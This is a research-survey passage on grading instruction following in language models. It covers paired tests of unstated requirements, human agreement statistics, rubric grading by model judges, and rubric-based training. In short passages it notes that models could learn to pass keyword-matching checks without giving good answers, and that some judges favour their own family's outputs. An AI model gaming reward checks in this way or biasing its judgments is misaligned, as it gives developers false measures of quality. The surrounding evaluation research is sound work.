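| Knowledge of the world | write an essay that shows familiarity with Taiwan's issues | require "Taipei", "Beijing" and "democracy" | an essay with those words and a false claim about Taiwan's status | an accurate essay on the island's energy supply |

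The instructions about tone and overexplaining come from Zhou and colleagues. A programmer whose check accepts 150 to 300 words decides something the user left open, since the right amount of detail depends on how hard the question is and how much the reader already knows. Some real instructions are even harder to define precisely. One user in RealInstruct wanted a follow-up email with "high complexity and burstiness" that was also as brief as possible.

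People may recognize a good story when they read it, but nobody can list all the good ones in advance for a program to compare against. Zhou and Shbita argue that tasks like this don't have even a finite set of reference answers. In another of their examples, a program can do part of the grading by checking whether a diagram written in Mermaid, a text format for drawing diagrams, is valid. But the same description can lead to several valid diagrams, and someone still has to judge whether a given one puts the steps in a logical order and leaves nothing out.

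*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of model judges, uses the painting instruction as an example of a condition that decides which other condition applies. A programmer could look up the Mona Lisa and write a check for that one prompt, but the check wouldn't work for a different painting. The paper also points out that a simple count can be hard to automate if it applies to only part of an answer. For "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words", the program has to find the titles first, and it may mistake an introductory sentence for one of them. An instruction to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling is even harder to check, because the program also has to work out what each word means in its sentence.

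The Taiwan example comes from the guidelines that Ferraz and colleagues gave their paid annotators. The essay in the example claims that the United States now recognizes Taiwan as a sovereign state, which the guidelines refute with a news report. They also advise annotators to do a quick web search when they don't know enough to judge an answer. Two careful people who did so would probably agree. So even when a short program can't check whether a response follows an instruction, the judgment isn't necessarily a matter of opinion. The same is true of the restaurant example, since almost everyone would agree that three steakhouses are a poor recommendation for a vegetarian.

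### Requirements that users leave unstated

Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away does not mention that the car has to get there too. This question spread on social media in February 2026 because all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a later test of 53 models, only five reliably answered correctly.

A program could easily count how many models answer "drive", but a model that recommended driving everywhere would get full marks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore put questions in pairs. In one version the unstated requirement applies, and in the other a small change removes it. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, walking is the sensible choice. Let $p_A$ be how often a model picks the option that respects the requirement when it applies, and $p_R$ how often it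 picks the same option when the requirement is gone. The paired score is a form of balanced accuracy:

$$\text{paired score} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2}.$$

A model that always says "drive" has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so it scores 50%.

The main test, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the requirement, because a lamp, unlike a couch, is light enough to carry. Ten models answered each question seven times by choosing between two options. The table shows results for five of the models and for the people who checked the questions.

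| | Respects the requirement when it applies ($p_A$) | Acts on it when it is gone ($p_R$) | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |

All ten models applied a missing requirement more often than they overlooked a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never failed when the requirement applied, which would put it first on an ordinary test, but it came fourth on the paired score. Models also still overlooked real requirements. When something had to be physically present, such as the car, they respected the requirement only 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the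 average model chose driving 46% of the time.

An experiment with seven smaller or open models suggests how a model can be right by luck. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash and measured how strongly each model preferred walking. Six models preferred walking at 100 meters in every wording of the question. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, but it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop ten meters away. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way whether or not the car was needed.

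A program could grade CORE-100 because the researchers had already done the difficult work of identifying the requirement behind each question, limiting the answers to two, and having five raters judge every version. A general rule would not have replaced that work. A model judge given the hidden requirement in its grading notes marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the requirement no longer applied.

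Unstated requirements also matter when a model acts for the user. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models as agents on a simulated phone. For example, a user who wants old documents deleted to free up space presumably does not want to lose current projects or files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so this figure does not measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Two experts also had to agree that users in general would expect each requirement, which helps exclude requirements that reflect only a test author's personal habits.

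A model cannot infer everything a user leaves out. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) separates what the user states from the unstated assumptions and detailed requirements that a complete answer depends on, and notes that a model can either infer these or ask about them. A model can infer that a vegetarian wants vegetarian food, but not which city the user is in. The program that counts three restaurant names would fail a model for asking about the city, even though the model could only guess at names without knowing it.

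### How far people agree

If people reliably agreed about open-ended instructions, the difficulty would be cost, and better software might eventually solve it. The most relevant figures come from RealInstruct's judging set, which has 982 constraints, and IF-RewardBench, which has 842 instructions and about 6,000 answers. The two sets of figures measure different things, although they look comparable.

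| Source | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Ferraz and colleagues | 28.3% of samples needed a second review | labels from two pools of crowdworkers and two versions of GPT-4 |
| Ferraz and colleagues | kappa 0.44 | the two pools of crowdworkers |
| Ferraz and colleagues | alpha 0.61 | the two pools and the researchers |
| Wen and colleagues | kappa 0.67 (92% raw agreement) | two annotators who labelled the same answers separately |
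| Wen and colleagues | kappa 0.87 (95% raw agreement) | annotators in a later checking round and the final labels |
| Wen and colleagues | F1 of 0.744 on failed constraints | a new group of annotators and the final labels |

The 28.3% overstates how often people disagreed, because a sample could need a second review when only the models' labels conflicted. If each pool of people passed about 81% of constraints, the same share as in the final labels, their kappa of 0.44 means the pools disagreed on roughly 17%. Alpha, which extends kappa to more than two graders, is higher here because the researchers agreed with each pool more than the pools agreed with each other.

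In IF-RewardBench, kappa rose from 0.67 in the first round to 0.87 in the checking round, but the rise does not show that people came to agree independently. Annotators in the checking round could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, and the researchers compared them with final labels that these annotators had helped to correct. The checking round also covered pairs in which one answer had failed a constraint that the other met, so failures were more common and agreement by chance was less likely. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 76% in the first round and 62% in the second. With the same raw agreement but 62% chance agreement, the first round's kappa would have been about 0.79, so the different mix of answers could account for more than half of the rise. The first-round figure is the better guide to how far trained people agree when they work alone.

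F1 on failed constraints measures how well graders find failures. With $TP$ as the failures they correctly flag, $FP$ as the passes they wrongly flag and $FN$ as the failures they miss,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Suppose 100 constraints fail according to the final labels and the new annotators also flag 100. An F1 of 0.744 then means about 74 of their flags are right, 26 are wrong, and they miss 26 failures. On constraints that pass, the same people scored 0.923. Part of that gap arises because passes outnumbered failures by about three to one, so the same number of mistakes makes up a larger share of the failures. Still, developers most need to find the failures. The crowdworkers in RealInstruct did about as well, with 0.759 for one pool and 0.669 for the other.

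### Carelessness, unclear instructions and taste

Two graders may disagree because one was not paying attention, because the instruction has two reasonable readings, or because they find different things funny. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise to remove, and disagreement from people's beliefs and experiences as signal to record. A remedy meant for one cause can do harm when the disagreement has a different cause.

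*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to find careless labels in a task where people label how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the two contradict each other. Annotators explain their labels and later check the explanations. If an annotator no longer accepts their own explanation for a label, the label was probably a mistake. Comparing workers with one another takes less work but is less fair. Ferraz and colleagues warned their crowdworkers that they might lose future work if their answers differed too much from other people's. This discourages careless answers, but it also gives a worker with an unusual sense of humor a reason to guess what the majority will say.

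If an instruction is unclear, more careful graders will not help, and someone has to clarify it or split it into narrower criteria. In RealInstruct, reviewers rewrote constraints so that each could stand alone and separated unrelated conditions, but agreement among crowdworkers was only 0.44 (kappa). Clarifying an instruction after the fact can also change its meaning. If a researcher decides that "for a high school student" means no technical terms, graders may agree more, but they are grading the researcher's instruction instead of the user's.

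When people disagree because their tastes differ, their different verdicts should be kept. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagreed about which of two answers was better. They read 50 disputed pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and could assign more than one cause to each disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example of a request |
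|---|---|---|---|
| How long the answer should be | 38% | 44% | whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift |
| How to format it | 20% | 32% | the difference between two styles of hot pot |
| Two valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% | pretend to be a database server |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% | a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% | a question about number theory |

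Style or an unclear request contributed to more than 75% of the disagreements. That figure can't be applied to disagreements about constraints, because these annotators were choosing the answer they preferred, and a length limit from the user would have settled many of the disputes about length. The causes were also hard to tell apart. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs separately, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

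Causes of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that people with different backgrounds may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways, so some of what looks like a difference in taste may disappear once the wording is clear. To separate the causes, the same people could grade the answers again after a break, then once more after the instruction is clarified. Verdicts that change after the break suggest carelessness, and disagreements that end after the clarification suggest unclear wording. The remaining disagreement is the best available estimate of how much the graders differ in taste.

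### Whether disagreement leaves nothing to measure

One could argue that no grader, human or automatic, can correctly judge whether an answer has a funny tone. On this view, a verdict can be correct only if there is a fact about whether the answer satisfies the instruction, and for a funny tone that fact could only be what competent readers think. Since competent readers disagree, there would be no such fact, and a score would reflect only who did the grading.

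The argument works for some answers but not for the instruction as a whole. Readers may disagree about a dry joke, but nobody thinks a list of tax deadlines has a funny tone, and a model that returns one has failed. Vague words usually have cases where they clearly apply and cases where they clearly don't, with disputed cases in between. The high raw agreement in IF-RewardBench suggests that most verdicts are clear, although many of its constraints are objective. Wen and colleagues also found that model judges fell furthest behind people on constraints about style and about playing a role or fitting a situation, which could hardly have happened if people's own verdicts were arbitrary.

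Answers that readers disagree about may still become more important. As models improve, fewer of their answers fail outright, so the choice between two good models depends more on the disputed ones. There are three ways to respond to this, each with a drawback.

Researchers can ask the person who made the request, on the view that this person's reaction matters rather than the opinion of readers in general. If a user wanted to laugh and did, the answer was funny enough, whatever anyone else thinks of it. But researchers who work from old conversation logs usually can't reach the users, and nobody can repeat the test later with the same people in the same situation. Users' verdicts also measure their satisfaction with an answer, and they can be satisfied with one that contains errors or breaks their constraints. Someone who asks for an essay about Taiwan may not notice a false claim in it,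 and someone who asked for 100 words may be delighted with 300.

Researchers can instead report the spread of judgments, for example that seven readers in ten found an answer funny. This gives up the idea of one correct verdict, but it leaves plenty to measure. If one model's jokes amuse seven readers in ten on average and another's amuse four, the first is funnier to that group, even if the readers disagree about every single joke. The spread has to be collected with care, however. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe how a set of yes-or-no verdicts on one item comes about:

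$$O = F(E\,\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the mix of verdicts that raters would consider reasonable after careful thought. A single rater may accept both yes and no. $E$ adds the raters' errors, $F$ represents how they choose when they must give one verdict, and $O$ is the mix of verdicts that the researchers see. Suppose ten readers find a joke borderline and would accept either verdict. If they have to choose, five may say yes and five no. Five readers who love the joke and five who hate it would produce the same result. To tell these cases apart, Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable.

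Collecting ten human verdicts on every check costs ten times as much as collecting one. A spread of verdicts also does not settle whether an answer that amuses six readers in ten should pass, so the developer has to set a threshold. If training rewards whatever most readers like, the model will learn the majority's taste and serve users with different tastes less well. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in reward models, which favored one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed.

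The easiest way to handle disagreement between graders is to leave out the disputed instructions. To enter CORE-100, a question needed the same verdict from at least four of five raters, among other conditions, and 100 of 141 candidates qualified. Wen and colleagues kept only the 71.2% of their answer comparisons that two annotators both considered correct and unambiguous. The remaining verdicts are easier to defend, but the score covers only the part of real use where people already agree. Filtering can also make human graders look better than they are, because the same ratings decide which questions stay in, as Li and colleagues acknowledge about their own human scores. A suite built this way could keep many word limits but lose many requests for humor, so a high score would give a developer little idea of whether users will find a model's jokes funny.

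## Grading with rubrics and model judges

A rubric can separate subjective criteria from clear ones, though it can't settle whether a post is funny. If a user asks for a funny holiday post without hashtags, a grader can use a rubric to score the two requirements separately, so that disagreement about the humor doesn't affect the clear verdict on the hashtags. A single grade for the whole post would mix the two.

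### From an instruction to a score

In rubric grading, someone splits the instruction into criteria, a model judge decides whether the response meets each one, and a formula combines the verdicts. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta does this. In one example, a user asked for hiking trails in the Ozarks and later wanted two of them replaced. An expert turned the instructions into seven criteria and graded a response against them.

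| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The answer recommends five to eight hikes in the Ozarks | yes |
| Each section has the trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header | no |
| One to three short paragraphs describe each hike | yes |
| The hikes run from shortest to longest by average time | yes |
| Each section ends with the time the hike takes | yes |
| The times have the form "Xhrs Xmins" | yes |
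| Different trails replace two from the previous answer | yes |

The headers were bold but not italic or underlined, so the answer met six of the seven criteria. Its share score is 6/7, or 0.86, and its all-or-nothing score is 0. A test's score is the average of the scores on its prompts.

The share score gives partial credit, but it treats all criteria alike. An answer loses one seventh whether it forgets the italics or recommends trails in the wrong state. The share score also depends on how finely someone splits the instruction into criteria. With separate criteria for bold, italic and underlined headers, the same answer would meet seven of nine criteria, and its share would fall from 86% to 78%. The all-or-nothing score, which suits a user who needs every condition met, would still be 0.

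### The AdvancedIF test

AdvancedIF has 1,645 dialogues in three categories. The last column of the table shows the all-or-nothing scores of GPT-5, the best model when Meta published the test.

| Category | Dialogues | Average turns | Average criteria | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request with many conditions | 402 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 86.9% |
| Conditions carried over from earlier messages | 736 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 73.9% |
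| Conditions in a system prompt | 507 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 72.8% |

For each dialogue, the same expert working for Surge AI wrote both the prompts and the rubrics, so the criteria should reflect what the prompt's author meant. Other people then reviewed each rubric. The experts kept a prompt only if a model's final answer had failed to follow it, which makes the test harder than ordinary use.

One model judge, o3-mini, grades each answer in a single call that includes the conversation, the answer and the whole rubric. The headline score is the average of the three categories. GPT-5 scored 77.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 74.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet 63.8%. Reasoning helped some models more than others. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's score fell by only 2.4 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 68.4% to 60.9%.

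Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF's rubric split from AdvancedIF prompts, so it gives a rough idea of how later models do on similar material. The best score on the split, 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, is close to GPT-5's on AdvancedIF. But the two tests use different judges and select cases in opposite ways. AdvancedIF kept prompts that a model had failed, and ComplexIF kept tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed at least once in up to eight attempts. The similar scores therefore don't mean that models stopped improving.

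### How judging errors add up

If a judge is right about 95% of criteria and its errors are independent, the probability that it grades an answer correctly on all $N$ criteria of a rubric is $0.95^N$, which is 66% for eight criteria. The table shows the same calculation for other judges and for rubrics about as long as AdvancedIF's.

| Judge's accuracy on one criterion | 6 criteria | 8 criteria | 10 criteria |
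|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| 95% | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| 90% | 53% | 43% | 35% |
| 85% | 38% | 27% | 20% |

A judge's errors are probably not independent. A judge that misreads the conversation may get several criteria wrong in the same answer, so at the same overall accuracy, more answers have no errors. With eight criteria and 95% accuracy, the share of answers graded without any errors could range from 60%, if no two errors fell in the same answer, to 95%, if the judge got every criterion wrong in some answers and none wrong in the rest. The 66% expected from independent errors is near the bottom of that range.

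A wrong verdict also doesn't always change an all-or-nothing grade. If an answer fails two criteria and the judge wrongly passes one, the answer still fails. For example, a hypothetical judge might pass 98% of the criteria an answer meets and 32% of those it doesn't. If a model's answers meet 90% of their criteria, this judge is right on 95% of the criteria (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68). If each answer has eight criteria and the judge's errors are independent, it passes 85% of the answers that meet all eight, 28% of those that fail one, and 9% of those that fail two.

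If the model's failures are independent too, this judge gives the right overall grade to about 81% of answers. Its false passes and false failures partly cancel in the average. The model meets every criterion in 43% of its answers, and the judge passes 49%. A developer who wants one number for the model may be able to accept that error, but the wrong grades are a bigger problem for one who wants to know which answers failed.

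Even a 5% error rate in a judge is large compared with the failure rate of a strong model. In ComplexIF's rubric split, the judges found that Claude Opus 4.6 met 94.5% of individual requirements and failed 5.5%. If a judge is wrong about 5% of criteria, many of the failures it reports for such a model may be grading errors.

Independence also hides repeated errors. If a judge applies the wrong definition of "formal", it will make the same mistake on many answers. A larger test won't correct this, because it only averages out random errors.

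### What a rubric leaves out

A judge could be right about every criterion and still pass a bad answer, because a rubric covers only what its author thought to include. None of the seven criteria for the hiking answer requires the hiking times to be accurate. An answer that gave two hours for a six-hour trail could get full marks if it listed the trails in order of the times it gave. He and colleagues avoided prompts that overlap with other abilities, such as factual accuracy, so that their test would measure only instruction following. This makes the score easier to interpret but a weaker guide to whether the answers are good.

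In another example, a kindergarten teacher asks for up to five question-and-answer jokes about the numbers one to ten, with fruit or vegetables in about half of them. One model's answer includes "What has 3 apples and is happy?", followed by a reply about a trio of tasty treats. This is barely a joke, but a rubric that listed only the teacher's stated conditions would pass it because it mentions a number and a fruit and has the right form.

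Omissions are probably more common when a model writes the rubric. Meta trained a model to write rubrics and compared its criteria with those of experts, using another model to match criteria with the same meaning. The F1 score was 0.790, up from 0.639 before training. If the model wrote as many criteria as the experts did, it missed about one in five of theirs, and about one in five of its own had no match. Some of its unmatched criteria may be good ones the experts overlooked.

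A rubric can include a broad criterion, such as whether the answer completes the task, to catch what the narrow ones miss. But judges are less accurate on broad criteria. In *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), o3-mini judged 81.4% of all test cases correctly, but only 72.4% of those on task completion.

### Testing judges on disputed criteria

RubricEval consists of 3,486 judgments, each about whether one answer meets one criterion. Pan and colleagues took instructions and human-written or human-checked rubrics from existing tests, and nine open models wrote the answers. Nearly two-thirds of the judgments use criteria from AdvancedIF.

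DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 then selected and labelled most of the cases. The four models first graded each rubric in one pass, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then graded the remaining criteria one at a time and gave reasons. The criteria on which they now agreed became the 2,034 easy cases. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 criteria on which these two agreed became the hard cases, and the researchers dropped the others.

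The table shows the balanced accuracy of eight judges. Only four of them graded both sets.

| Judge | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

On the hard cases, GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance, although many instruction-following tests have used it as their judge. Judges would do better on a random sample of criteria. The researchers kept about a sixth of the 20,685 criteria they started with, and even the easy cases had divided four strong judges at first.

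The way the researchers selected the hard cases also guaranteed low scores for some judges. When four judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, so the four could not average more than 75% accuracy in the verdicts used to select those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four, so its score of 55.7% partly reflects this selection.

o3 helped to set the labels it was scored against, because a case entered the hard set only if o3's verdict matched DeepSeek-R1's. This advantage did not guarantee a high score, since o3 reached 84.8% but DeepSeek-R1, which had the same advantage, reached only 73.6%. Gemini 3 Pro had no part in the labelling, so its 83.0% is better evidence of what a good judge can do.

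The labels are imperfect. Two people checked a random sample of 160 cases and agreed with 85% of the labels. A judge that always matched these people would score about 85%, so o3 and Gemini 3 Pro may be close to the highest score the labels can support.

Pan and colleagues also compared grading the whole rubric at once with grading one criterion at a time. Grading one at a time raised Qwen2.5 32B's balanced accuracy from 69.9% to 77.4%. GPT-4.1's rose more, from 70.4% to 82.2%, but its own one-at-a-time verdicts had helped to label the easy cases. Qwen's gain is fairer evidence, though it may still overstate the benefit, because every case in the set had caused trouble when judges graded whole rubrics. AdvancedIF and ComplexIF both send the whole rubric in one call, which is cheaper than making a separate call for each criterion.

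### Failures that judges miss

People rather than models labelled the answers in IF-RewardBench. Wen and colleagues tested how well judges identify which criteria an answer meets and which it fails. They also ranked several answers to the same instruction by the share of criteria each judge marked as met, and used Kendall's tau to compare each judge's rankings with people's preferences.

| Grader | F1 on criteria met | F1 on criteria failed | Tau |
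|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

The best judges nearly matched people at recognizing when an answer meets a criterion, but they differed much more at finding failures. A developer who used Qwen2.5 7B as a judge would learn little about where a model goes wrong.

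The results support splitting instructions into criteria. When judges compared whole answers in pairs without a list of criteria, Gemini 3 Flash's tau fell from 0.572 to 0.513, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 0.395 to 0.288. The drop was especially large for instructions with system prompts, where DeepSeek's tau halved. However, people had corrected the lists, so lists written by a model alone might help less.

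Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict also helped. With five votes, GLM-4.6's tau rose from 0.422 to 0.484, but further votes added nothing. Voting can remove random errors, but not errors the judge makes every time.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) lets judges give a third verdict, "partial", for criteria that an answer only partly meets. Of its 653 criteria, human annotators labelled 555 yes, 65 no and 33 partial, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 85% of the time. The table compares this hypothetical judge with some of the real ones. Average F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the three labels. The last column shows how many verdicts changed at least once when the judge graded the same answer five times.

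| Judge | Accuracy | Average F1 | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is barely more accurate than a judge that always marks yes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less accurate. Average F1 is a better measure because it drops when a judge misses the rarer labels. Judges did worst on the partial cases, which they marked yes more often than partial. If a rubric allowed only yes and no, judges would probably pass many partly met criteria.

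The judges in all three tests are older than the best models of late 2026, which probably make fewer judging mistakes. But the newer models also write better answers, and Wen and colleagues found that answers from stronger models were harder to judge.

### What happens when the judge changes

If judges make different mistakes, the same answers will get different scores. To measure this, Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same set of answers from 14 models. The table shows the share of rubric tasks that each judge marked as fully passed.

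| Model graded | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B | Judge: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 69.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Average of all 14 models | 68.1% | 64.3% | 61.2% |

The highest and lowest scores that judges gave the same model differed by 5.0 to 8.7 points. These gaps came from disagreement on relatively few criteria. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the criteria they both graded. Because most criteria passed, much of that agreement could have come by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64.

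The judges ranked the 14 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97 between each pair of judges. But as with comparisons between tests, a high correlation over a wide range of models can hide disagreement about models with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.8 points when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and lost by 3.6 points when GPT-5.5 was.

Claude Opus 4.6 may also have favored its own family when judging. Its pass rate for its own answers was 8.3 points higher than the other two judges' average, and its pass rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers was 8.0 points higher. Across all 14 models, the difference was about 5.3 points. Any favoritism did not decide first place, because Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first under all three judges. GPT-OSS 120B also favored its own answers, but it favored those of two unrelated weak models more.

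Judges can differ by much more than nine points. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from Qwen2.5 7B on CFBench, a Chinese test with ten categories of constraint. When the judges graded each rubric in one pass without explaining themselves, the model's scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they graded one criterion at a time and reasoned first, the range narrowed to 62–74%. GPT-5's 77.9% on AdvancedIF was graded by o3-mini, and another judge could score it several points higher or lower.

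### Programs for counts, judges for the rest

Programs can check some criteria without a model judge. In ComplexIF's rubric split, they decide 2,044 of the 10,003 criteria, including word counts, required phrases and formatting marks. These verdicts were the same whichever judge graded the rest.

In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the work in the same way. They use scripts to check lengths, formats and keywords because language models are known to be bad at exact counting. A model judge grades the criteria about meaning. The judge always comes from a different developer than the model it grades, which should reduce any tendency to favor its own writing. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o grades Claude's.

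The evidence that judges are bad at checking lengths is mixed, however. RubricEval's results by type of criterion show how much it depends on the judge:

| Type of criterion | GPT-4o | Qwen3 235B | GPT-OSS 120B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number or length | 68.7% | 78.6% | 86.6% | 88.6% |
| Order of items | 61.3% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Format | 66.8% | 75.9% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Style and tone | 79.0% | 79.4% | 87.0% | 79.0% |

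As a judge, GPT-4o was clearly worse at numbers and order than at tone. o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, showed the opposite pattern. In IF-RewardBench, judges also generally did better on numbers and formats than on style. Counting therefore seems to be a weakness of only some judges, and reasoning seems to reduce it.

Programs are still better for checking counts, since even a judge that gets 89% of them right makes mistakes that a correct program would not. A judge is most useful for criteria with no exact rule.

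Some criteria need both a model judge and a program. If a user wants ten titles of at most eight words each, the model could pick out the titles and the program could count the titles and the words in each.

### Turning criteria into code

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, try to replace the judge altogether. A language model reads each criterion once and writes a Python function that scores any answer for it. From then on, grading requires no model. Let $f_i(x, y)$ be the score that function $i$ gives to answer $y$ for request $x$, $m_i$ the highest score it can give, and $p_i$ the number of points for that criterion, which is negative for faults. The total is

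$$E(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, f_i(x, y)}{\sum_{i:\,p_i > 0} p_i\, m_i}.$$

Anyone can read the code and see why an answer lost points. The code can also contain conditions that a plain list cannot express. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the code can penalize answers that recommend amoxicillin.

The researchers tested the programs on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. HealthBench covers medical questions, ArgQuality covers arguments, and HelpSteer covers general requests. The criteria were broad qualities such as accuracy, clarity and helpfulness, which are harder to turn into code than most constraints. The table shows how often each method scored the better answer higher, counting ties as errors, and its average time in seconds.

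| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 choosing directly | 64% | 90% | 79% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 30B judging with a rubric | 52% | 76% | 62% | 1.69 |
| Programs by GPT-5.5 | 53% | 81% | 64% | 0.011 |
| Programs by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48% | 82% | 75% | 0.009 |
| Programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 76% | 65% | 0.023 |

The fastest programs often matched or beat the judge in about 1/190 of the time. Some versions could also call ready-made text-analysis tools, and one of those versions reached 91% on ArgQuality. But that was the best of nine versions, and no version was best on all three tests.

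The judge in the comparison was also weak. On ArgQuality, the smaller Qwen3 14B reached 90% when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. On the medical questions, none of the nine versions did much better than chance.

The published code suggests why. GPT-5.5's function for checking whether an argument is cogent mostly looks for words that often appear in good arguments. A text gets ten out of ten if it has at least 40 words, includes "because", "therefore", "for example" and "however", and repeats enough of the longer words in the question, even if the words are in an order that makes no sense. The function also treats "so" as a sign that the argument has a conclusion, and it counts the "so" inside other words, such as "some".

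Keyword matching can also penalize good answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's function for medical accuracy flags an answer as possibly self-contradictory if it contains both "safe" and "dangerous", or "should" and "should not". A careful answer about when a drug is safe and when it is dangerous would lose points. Dhole and colleagues warn that models could learn to pass such checks without giving good answers, especially if developers used the checks as training rewards.

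### Training on rubric verdicts

Meta instead used a model judge for this purpose. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick on prompts from Surge, with rubrics from the rubric-writing model. Llama 4 Maverick received a reward of 1 if the judge found that its response met every criterion, and 0 otherwise.

They first had to improve the judge, which was another copy of Llama 4 Maverick. They trained it to imitate experts' verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts. Then they had it grade responses to about 14,000 more, and rewarded it on each rubric by the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. This second stage is a form of RLVR, since a program can check whether two yes-or-no verdicts match. The judge's F1 score against experts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

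The table shows how training with this judge affected the model. MultiChallenge, a test made by other researchers, uses multi-turn conversations and has a rubric for each one.

| Llama 4 Maverick | AdvancedIF | MultiChallenge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.4 | 37.4 | 89.9 |
| After training | 58.1 | 40.3 | 90.0 |

The gain on AdvancedIF is substantial, and o3-mini, not the training judge, did the grading, so the model was not simply exploiting quirks of the judge it trained with. But Surge supplied the prompts for both training and the test, which probably made the test more familiar to the model. The gain on MultiChallenge amounts to about eight of its 273 conversations, which chance could explain. The researchers did not measure response quality separately, so they may have missed a loss of quality like those that training on code checks can cause.

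They also tried rewarding the share of criteria met, which gives the model credit for partial progress. This produced an average AdvancedIF score of 53.6, compared with 58.1 for the all-or-nothing reward. The share reward did better on conditions carried over from earlier messages (64.4 against 56.4), but it lowered the score on single requests from 60.7 before training to 49.8. AdvancedIF also uses all-or-nothing scoring, which favors a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

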